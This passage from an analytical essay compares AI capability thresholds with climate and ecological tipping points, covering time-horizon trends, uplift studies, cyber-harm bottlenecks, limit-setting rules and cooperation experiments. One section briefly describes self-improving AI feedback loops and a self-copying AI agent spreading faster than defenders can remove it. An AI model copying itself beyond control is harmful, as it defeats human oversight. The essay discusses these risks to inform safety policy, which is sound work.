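| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 of 20 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 36% |
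| 0.99 | 19.8 of 20 | 82% |

As accuracy improves, the number of correct steps rises gradually from 16 to 19, but the share of tasks finished starts near zero and triples with each small gain.

This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they became good enough at predicting text in general, even when scoring gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A cyberattack that gets through 19 steps and fails at the 20th may do little damage, so a smooth gain in accuracy per step can still produce a steep gain in what an attacker can achieve.

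How steep a curve looks also depends on its units. Ecologists can measure carbon in tonnes, and every tonne is the same amount of carbon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale, because one more point on a benchmark does not always represent the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, changing the scale can flatten many reported jumps or create new ones. A true break, where ability skips from one level to another with nothing in between, would remain under any continuous change of scale, but most people mean something much weaker when they describe a jump.

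### Time horizons and the reasoning models

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates the model can complete in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

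A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year. This growth is steady and exponential, without jumps, but models can still go quite quickly from having almost no chance at a particular task to being likely to complete it. A job that takes a skilled person 270 hours is ten times too long for the best public models today. If the trend holds, a year from now a model will have a 50% chance of finishing it.

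The overall trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) noted that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that fitting reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With that much uncertainty, a model could seem to jump past a capability threshold, or to stop just short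 of it, because of which long tasks happened to be in the test.

The units of measurement can also make progress look like a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken has almost no bearing on how hard the task is for AI. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, would take a much larger improvement.

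METR plots horizons against the date, so the graph shows how fast ability is growing, not how it responds to computation. Hughes and colleagues drew the same distinction for ecosystems. Steady growth over time might hide a series of small jumps, and a sudden acceleration might only mean that developers started spending more.

There is good evidence of one break, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at a coding problem and no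 outside tools, showed no break.

Developers produced much of this gain with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The best-documented jump in recent years may therefore not extend far beyond those subjects. It came from a change of method, and extending the trend line for older models would not have predicted it.

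### A break in pretraining loss

A second break appeared in November 2026, this time in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before most of the reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) published the figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next fragment of text used to rise by about 2% a year and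 now rises by about 17%.

The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) but concedes it is possible, because OpenAI's test sample is small and the company changed how its models divide text into fragments.

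*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using much more computing power than it had for earlier models. If this is right, the break reflects one company catching up and isn't evidence of how models in general respond to computation. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so OpenAI's troubles may not fully explain the break.

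Techkoll reports that broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

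In one case capability jumped while loss barely changed, and in another loss bent sharply with no visible bend in capability. Neither measure would have given reliable warning of a change in the other. A smooth index is also weak evidence that no single skill has jumped, because it averages many tests, much as the pooled field results of Hillebrand and colleagues blurred thresholds in particular ecosystems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator could therefore know next year's loss exactly and still not know what the model could do.

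### What novices and agents accomplish

Knowing the answers to a biology test is different from getting an experiment to work. To test how AI affects practical work, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of making a virus.

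In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

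That pattern resembles the 20-step calculation. Completing a whole sequence is scored all-or-nothing, so people can improve at every step while hardly anyone finishes. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn many novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about how close they came, and the models it used are now well over a year old.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems related to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice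 using them, so the novices probably didn't make full use of them.

The gap between the two trials suggests that practical skill limits amateurs more than knowledge does. A better chatbot might close that gap gradually by spotting errors in photographs or giving clearer instructions. The gap might also close abruptly if automated laboratories took over the manual work.

AI agents accomplish less in real computer work than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Vague or impossible requests may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who set a capability threshold in benchmark hours could badly misjudge what an agent would achieve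 in an office.

The benchmarks mostly leave out judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that is excellent at well-defined tasks but poor at choosing among them may accomplish little on its own. A moderate improvement in its judgment could then let it use a great deal of ability that it already had.

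### From accomplishment to harm

The last relationship is unusually easy to observe in software security, because firms count both the flaws that people find and those that attackers use. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the public record for 2026 held more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

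If the number of discovered flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 700 to 1,400. The figures show no apparent jump, and if every exploited flaw does about the same damage, harm has grown in proportion to discovery. Harm may still grow faster, since attackers could yet exploit flaws that researchers published only recently.

Harm could also stay flat for a long time and then climb. A criminal gang might find 10 software flaws a month, write working attacks for 5 of them and have enough skilled people to carry out 2 break-ins. If AI helps the gang find 100 flaws and write 50 working attacks a month, it still carries out only 2 break-ins because it has no more skilled people. If AI agents then learn to run the break-ins, the number can rise to 50 with no other improvement.

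An observer who tracked only the first two skills would have seen them grow tenfold without consequence and might have concluded that they were harmless. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment method that looks for such bottlenecks by examining how each of an AI system's capabilities could hold back the rest. But removing the gang's bottleneck doesn't necessarily cause a sudden jump in harm. If agents take over the break-ins gradually, harm rises gradually too, and if defenders find a way to block the agents, it falls back to 2 a month.

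### Where a real threshold could lie

AI capabilities could reach a tipping point through feedback, as the 100 linked regions could, because AI systems can do research that makes their successors more capable.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into stages. Better models do more research, which adds to the total research effort unless a shortage of computing power for experiments limits it. More effort produces better models. If each unit of improvement leads, through these stages, to *r* further units, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. At 0.5 the loop doubles the original improvement, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, improvement continues until something else runs out.

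Here *r* is the product of the strengths of the stages, so a small change in one of them can matter a great deal. With invented strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.2, *r* is 0.9. If cheaper experiments raised the 0.5 to 0.6, *r* would rise to 1.08, and passing 1 would mean crossing a system threshold in the full sense.

There is little evidence on the value of *r*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson takes the finding as a strong sign that AI will soon automate AI research, but only a moderate one that progress will then keep accelerating, because computing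 power could become a bottleneck later.

The blogger nostalgebraist has since offered a different explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Both speed-ups may have had the same cause, which reached Anthropic later. Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubling doesn't show that *r* is near 1, since in the simple model above an *r* of 0.5 would double the pace and then hold it steady.

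The threshold for an engineered disease lies in the outbreak, not in the AI model. If each patient infects 0.9 others, the outbreak dies out after about ten cases, but if each infects 1.1, it keeps spreading until people become immune or change their behaviour. AI assistance might gradually raise the chance of an outbreak that keeps spreading, but the damage from a single one would not be gradual. A self-copying AI agent would have a similar threshold, at the point where it copied itself onto new computers faster than defenders could remove it.

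Fraud and most cyberattacks lack self-sustaining feedback, because each crime takes new effort. Their harm grows gradually as AI becomes more capable, though it may grow faster when a bottleneck disappears. A capability threshold for these dangers is purely a chosen limit, and a developer can justify it only by stating how much harm is acceptable. For self-improving or self-copying AI, the developer would also need evidence of where the feedback becomes self-sustaining, and a safety margin while that point is unknown.

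## The climate boundary: setting a limit when the threshold's position is uncertain

Climate scientists widely accept that parts of the climate, such as the great ice sheets, have system thresholds, but they can't say exactly where these lie. A developer of self-improving AI would face a similar problem, since feedback may become self-sustaining at a point that nobody can locate. Scientists have argued for 17 years over how to set a climate limit under this uncertainty.

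### How ancient ice led to a limit of 350

Rockström and colleagues based the 2009 limit largely on evidence of when ice sheets first formed. Over the past 65 million years, carbon dioxide in the air fell and the planet cooled. The geological data they used suggest that the Earth stayed largely free of ice until the concentration dropped to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. If ice sheets formed somewhere between 550 and 350 ppm as the concentration fell, a rise through the same range might eventually melt some of them. The researchers treated that range as the zone of uncertainty and set the limit at its lower end, 350 ppm.

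The 2009 paper acknowledged that an ice sheet doesn't necessarily melt at the carbon dioxide concentration at which it formed. Its white surface reflects sunlight and its summit stands high in cold air, so it can survive in a climate too warm to have created it. The melting thresholds may therefore be higher than the zone of uncertainty implies, which would make the 350 ppm boundary more cautious than it looks.

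The paper estimates more warming than climate models of the time did. Those models gave about 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but they included only fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. Including slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C. If *S* is the warming per doubling and *C* is the carbon dioxide concentration in ppm, the eventual warming is roughly *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where 280 ppm is the pre-industrial level.

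| Carbon dioxide | Warming with fast feedbacks (*S* = 3) | Warming with slow feedbacks too (*S* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm | 1.0°C | 1.9°C |
| 450 ppm | 2.1°C | 4.1°C |
| 550 ppm | 2.9°C | 5.8°C |

At 350 ppm, even the higher estimate of warming is just under 2°C, the "guardrail" that governments were discussing before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. That guardrail combined projected damage with value judgments and what seemed politically realistic. Rockström and colleagues wanted a limit based on thresholds instead.

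The 2009 paper also set a limit of 1 watt per square metre on extra heating. The two limits were roughly equivalent at the time because airborne particles cooled the planet about as much as methane and other gases warmed it. The paper warned that this balance could change, and it has. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives carbon dioxide as 426 ppm and extra heating as 3.1 watts per square metre, of which carbon dioxide would account for about 2.2. The heating is more than twice the top of its zone, so the climate boundary counts as "high risk" even though carbon dioxide is still inside its zone.

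The 2015 revision lowered the top of the carbon dioxide zone from 550 to 450 ppm, citing changes already seen at about 400 ppm, including more intense heatwaves, more frequent heavy rain and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues kept both ends of the zone, which they equated with about 1 to 2°C of warming, but changed its meaning. They renamed it the zone of increasing risk and wrote that boundaries do not mark single threshold shifts. They also admitted that there was no complete scientific theory of when rising risk becomes very high.

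Neither revision moved the limit. When a limit is set at the lower end of a zone of uncertainty, new evidence about the upper end doesn't change it, even if that evidence shows the danger is closer.

### Which parts of the climate could tip

Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence on 16 parts of the climate that might tip, nine of them important to the whole Earth system and seven mainly to particular regions. For each, they estimated a range of warming within which its threshold might lie. Warming at the time, about 1.1°C, was already within the lower end of five of these ranges. Six tipping points become likely between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the death of tropical coral reefs.

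Some threshold estimates have very wide ranges. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north, is estimated to tip at 4°C of warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0°C. Van Westen and colleagues (2026) attribute the uncertainty partly to scarce evidence from past climates, few simulated collapses and biases in the models. Statistical early warnings don't resolve this uncertainty. In theory, a system close to tipping recovers more slowly from disturbances, but Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, describe other explanations for the same signals.

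How long the world stays above a threshold also matters. Ritchie and colleagues (2025) show that a system can pass its threshold briefly without tipping, and that limiting the time above 1.5°C would greatly reduce the risk. A 2026 review by many of the same researchers concludes that warming must peak below 2°C, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks*. The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points* adds that temperatures must then fall to about 1°C in the long term. That is close to the warming Richardson and colleagues associate with 350 ppm. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, co-wrote both the review and the 2009 paper.

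A system can also tip without reaching its threshold. Börner and Dijkstra show this in *To tip or not to tip* with a simple mathematical model that has a threshold at a pressure of 1. They raised the pressure steadily to 0.7 and held it there. The system stayed in its original state when the rise took a fifth of the simulation, but tipped when it took only a seventh. In another simulation, random shocks tipped the system while the pressure stayed at 0.22. A limit on pressure therefore gives incomplete protection unless it also accounts for how fast the pressure rises and for shocks.

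### Does talk of tipping points mislead policymakers?

In the most prominent recent criticism, *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue that the term lumps together changes that are abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, although these properties often occur separately. Ice sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but takes centuries. Arctic summer sea ice, which the 2009 planetary boundaries paper used as its example of a threshold, seems to shrink in proportion to warming, and most researchers no longer regard it as a tipping point.

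They also question whether every tipping point has a threshold. In at least some climate models, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical greenhouse gas emissions. If the real ocean behaves like that, scientists could not identify the temperature at which it collapses, however much they learned. They could still estimate the chance of collapse at each temperature, so this objection is stronger against setting a single number than against managing the risk with probabilities.

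Their main concern for policy is that people mistake political targets for physical thresholds. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found this confusion common among climate negotiators, and journalists and scientists have written about "the 1.5°C tipping point". If people believed that catastrophe began at exactly 1.50°C, they might support drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, to hold warming at 1.49°C. And if warming passed 1.5°C without a visible disaster, they might stop believing scientists or decide it was too late to act.

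Lenton told the environmental news site Grist that the critique misrepresents researchers' efforts to clarify the term and could mislead readers into thinking tipping points don't exist. In Lenton's experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. In the same article, Robert Kopp, who studies sea level at Rutgers University, argued that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy prompt action because people see them happen, but nobody will ever announce that the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing today. Kopp would prefer a phrase like "potential surprises".

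There is little evidence about how the public reacts to talk of tipping points. In one experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from those who read about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, likewise find no evidence in earlier research that talk of tipping points makes people more worried or more likely to act. These findings undermine the case for using the term to motivate people, but they don't show that it does harm. Kopp and colleagues present their claims about despair and lost credibility as hypotheses for others to test.

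Börner and Dijkstra would keep the term but define it more strictly. Under their test, a system has tipped if its response departs from what a linear model predicts, the departure persists, and a known feedback explains it. That would settle some arguments about whether a change counts as tipping. But the test requires data from after the change, so no one can use it to decide where to set a limit beforehand.

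Kopp and colleagues are right about targets, and their advice to call them policy benchmarks fits the original distinction between boundaries and thresholds. AI developers risk the same loss of credibility. If a company announces that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and nothing visible happens, people may ignore the next announcement. The company could reduce that risk by explaining that it set the threshold below the level it considers dangerous.

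### Three rules for placing the limit

The 2009 rule sets the limit at the lower end of the zone of uncertainty, so it requires only an estimated range for the threshold. But the limit then depends on how widely experts draw that range and how sure they want to be that it contains the threshold. The rule also ignores the cost of staying within the limit.

Another rule derives the limit from an accepted probability of crossing the threshold. Baum and Handoh (2014) provide a basis for it in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*. They combine planetary boundaries with the study of global catastrophic risk, which covers threats to civilisation as a whole, such as nuclear war, and usually describes them by probability and severity. They call the combined framework Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature and illustrate it with the phosphorus cycle.

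For example, suppose the ice sheets have a single threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 550 ppm. Each extra ppm then adds half a percentage point to the chance of having passed it. If people accept a 5% risk, the limit is 360 ppm. At 425 ppm, about today's level, the chance is 37.5%. If the range is only 350 to 450 ppm, the limit drops to 355 ppm and the chance at 425 ppm doubles to 75%.

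Other assumptions about the threshold give different results:

| Assumed position of the threshold | Limit for a 5% risk | Chance that 425 ppm has passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from 350 to 550 ppm | 360 ppm | 37.5% |
| Equally likely from 350 to 450 ppm | 355 ppm | 75% |
| Most likely at 450 ppm, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at 350 and 550 | 382 ppm | 28% |
| Bell curve centred on 450 ppm, with a standard deviation of 100 | 286 ppm | 40% |

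Three of the four assumptions put the threshold at 450 ppm on average and give similar estimates of the danger at 425 ppm, but the limits they imply differ much more. The bell curve would put the limit barely above the pre-industrial 280 ppm, although the ice sheets have survived at about that level for thousands of years. Limits based on a small accepted risk depend on the improbable end of the distribution, where evidence is usually weakest.

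The ice sheets' survival at 425 ppm is only weak evidence that the world hasn't yet passed the threshold, because ice sheets respond over centuries. And if the zone means only that risk increases, as Richardson and colleagues now use the term, these percentages don't apply.

The probability rule also requires a stricter limit when there are several thresholds. If the thresholds' positions are independent, a limit with a 5% risk of crossing each of 16 thresholds has a 56% risk of crossing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>). An AI company with several capability thresholds would have the same problem if it accepted a small risk for each without calculating the combined risk.

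The remaining rule weighs costs against benefits. *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* combines two methods from economics. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes a limit as given and finds the cheapest way to respect it. Cost-benefit analysis sets the limit by tightening it until further tightening would cost more than the harm it prevents.

Mathias, Anderies and Janssen's *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (2017) also took the limits as given and used an economic model to find policies that would meet them. To stay below 550 ppm until 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by at least 33% by 2055, or 46% if it delayed. To return to 350 ppm by 2100, it would have to become carbon neutral before 2060 and remove carbon dioxide from the air.

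Setting the limit by cost-benefit analysis requires a value for the catastrophe. Suppose that crossing the threshold would reduce the world's welfare by 100 units, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 550 ppm. Each extra ppm then adds 0.5 units of expected loss. A looser limit also saves money on cutting emissions. Say the first ppm above 350 saves money worth 1 unit of welfare, and each further ppm saves 0.01 units less than the one before. The saving from each extra ppm exceeds the added expected loss until 400 ppm, so the calculation sets the limit there. The limit would fall to 350 ppm if the catastrophe's toll were 200 units, and rise to 425 ppm if it were 50.

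The probability rule contains a hidden judgment of the same kind. At its 5% limit of 360 ppm, allowing one more ppm would save 0.9 units. Anyone who refuses that saving must think the extra ppm adds at least 0.9 units of expected loss, and therefore that crossing the threshold would cause a loss of at least 180 units. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of stating this value openly, but nobody can reliably measure the loss of an ice sheet, let alone of a civilisation.

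### Margins for an AI capability threshold

The climate limit needs a margin mainly because nobody knows where the thresholds lie. Measurement is a smaller problem, since carbon dioxide concentration is known very accurately and changes slowly. The 417 ppm that Richardson and colleagues used in 2023 is only about 2% below the 2026 reading. For AI, measurement error and growth between tests can each require a larger margin than they do for carbon dioxide.

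Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. The company tests every six months, and the ability of its best model doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reports for mostly software tasks. Between tests, that ability grows by a factor of 2<sup>6/3.6</sup>, or about 3.2. If the best model scored 40 hours in January, its successor could reach 127 hours before the July test, and staff might already be using it. To act before a model reaches 100 hours, the company must set its trigger at 31 hours.

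The margin must also cover the time it takes to prepare safeguards, and errors in the test, such as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for systematic error. The general formula is

trigger = dangerous level ÷ (2<sup>(*t* + *p*)/*d*</sup> × *e*),

where *t* is the time between tests, *p* the time needed to prepare safeguards, *d* the doubling time and *e* the possible error as a factor.

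| What the margin covers | Trigger with tests every six months | Trigger with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 31 hours | 82 hours |
| Also two months to prepare safeguards | 21 hours | 56 hours |
| Also a measurement error of 2.3 | 9 hours | 24 hours |

More frequent testing would shrink the margin, and so would preparing safeguards in advance, but neither reduces measurement error. In this example, the best public models, at up to 27 hours, would already have crossed both triggers in the last row, although they are far from the assumed danger level.

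The formula assumes steady growth, but progress can speed up, as it did when reasoning models arrived. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, ability would grow tenfold between six-monthly tests, and a trigger set at a third of the dangerous level would come too late. A developer could guard against this by also testing after any major change in training method.

Rapid change may also be dangerous in itself, as in Börner and Dijkstra's model. If AI became better at finding software flaws over ten years, defenders might keep up by repairing them. The same improvement in six months could leave many systems exposed. A capability threshold would not distinguish the two cases, so a regulator worried about defenders' ability to adapt might also want to limit how fast developers release more capable models.

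### Who could estimate where the danger lies

Climate scientists can estimate a probability distribution for a threshold's position from the geological record and models they can run many times. For AI, there is no record of earlier civilisations that built self-improving systems, and the most important thresholds may depend on conditions that no test reproduces. A distribution for AI would therefore have to rely largely on judgment.

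Independent evaluators such as METR could supply some of the evidence needed to set a limit, but they know much less about how a model's abilities lead to harm than about how it performs on tests. Developers have more information about their own models, but they also profit from a high limit. Their claims can be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence about its speed of progress. A regulator could instead ask a panel of experts for estimates, as analysts already do when they model AI-assisted cyberattacks. But if the experts all based their estimates on the same few tests, their agreement would add little evidence.

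Experts who agree on a range could still get different limits from it. Suppose they think the dangerous task length lies between 50 and 800 hours. If every hour in that range is equally likely to be the threshold, accepting a 5% risk of crossing it gives a limit of about 88 hours. If every doubling is equally likely, the limit is about 57 hours. With six months between tests, the triggers are about 28 and 18 hours. The best public models would be just under the first trigger and well over the second, and nobody can tell from test results which way of spreading the probability is correct. In climate science, the choice between the first and third rows of the earlier table moved the limit by only about 6%.

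The experts might also be uncertain whether there is a threshold at all. Baum wrote in 2018 that a threshold for global catastrophe "may not even exist". In the climate example, if there were an 80% chance that a threshold existed between 350 and 550 ppm, the chance of having passed it at 425 ppm would fall from 37.5% to 30%. The limit for a 5% risk would rise slightly, to 362.5 ppm.

But if the chance that a threshold existed were 5% or less, the rule would impose no limit, because the risk of crossing could never exceed 5%. That would make no sense for fraud or most cyberattacks, which can cause very serious harm without any threshold. For self-improving AI, it would let someone who doubts that a threshold exists dismiss the limit. A developer who uses the probability rule therefore also needs a limit on gradual harm.

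Cost-benefit analysis can include gradual harm, but the result depends on who does the analysis. A company receives most of the profit from releasing a model and bears only part of any damage. In the climate example, a decision-maker who bore a tenth of the loss but received all the savings would raise the limit from 400 to 445 ppm, increasing the chance of crossing the threshold from 25% to 47.5%. Competition could push the limit higher still, and uncertainty about the threshold may make it harder for rivals to agree to hold back.

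For now, the lower-end rule suits AI best, because a range for the threshold's position is easier to defend than a full probability distribution. The range is still a judgment, and a company could set its lower end high enough to permit the company's next model. Someone other than the developer should set the range and publish the reasons for its lower end, along with the margins for growth and measurement error. If better evidence later supports a distribution, the regulator can calculate the risk implied by the existing limit and decide whether to move it.

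## Experiments on cooperation to avoid an uncertain threshold

A limit protects people only if those who could break it keep to it. Since 2008, researchers have used games to test when groups of players will pay to prevent a loss that would hit them all.

Manfred Milinski, an evolutionary biologist, ran the original game with colleagues in 2008. Six players each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90%, which the players knew. Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk of loss was 90%, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated that version of the game.

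A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 for certain if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Cooperation therefore left players clearly better off only at the highest risk, and even then half the groups failed. These players knew exactly how much they needed to raise and were uncertain only about whether disaster would follow if they failed.

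### Uncertainty about where and uncertainty about how bad

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about where the threshold lies from uncertainty about how much damage follows from crossing it. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost money.

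In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15. Other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel chose the unknown values after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
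|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Position of the threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold's position ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference. Players who didn't know where the threshold lay proposed higher targets than those who did, but bought about half as many chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas 82% bought fewer when it was unknown. In the basic version, each of the two failures happened because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

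### What the last chip is worth

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The tenth player can buy the missing 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. A player who bought only 14 would still lose the full €15, so the last €1 chip prevents a €15 loss. But if nobody else buys any chips, one player's 20 can't reach 150, and the best choice is to buy none. Talking helps because the players have to coordinate on reaching 150. Once everyone expects the others to aim for 150, nobody gains by breaking a promise. Barrett had argued in earlier theoretical work that fear of the catastrophe can then enforce an agreement by itself.

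If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves its buyer €0.15 on average (€15 ÷ 100). With the €0.05 return, a €1 chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, so a self-interested player would not buy it. But each of the other nine players also gains €0.20, which makes the chip worth €2 to the group. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if everyone paid, but each player does better by not paying.

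Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the threshold is known, the last chip needed to reach it still prevents the whole loss, which saves at least €10.

More generally, if the loss is *L*, the range is *R*, a chip costs *c* and returns *b* to its buyer, then buying makes sense for a self-interested player within the range only if

*L*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *R* ≤ *L*/(*c* − *b*).

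With these stakes, the range can be no wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to their existing results.

| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Average chips bought | Groups that removed all risk | Players who kept their pledges |
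|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 (the last chip) | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

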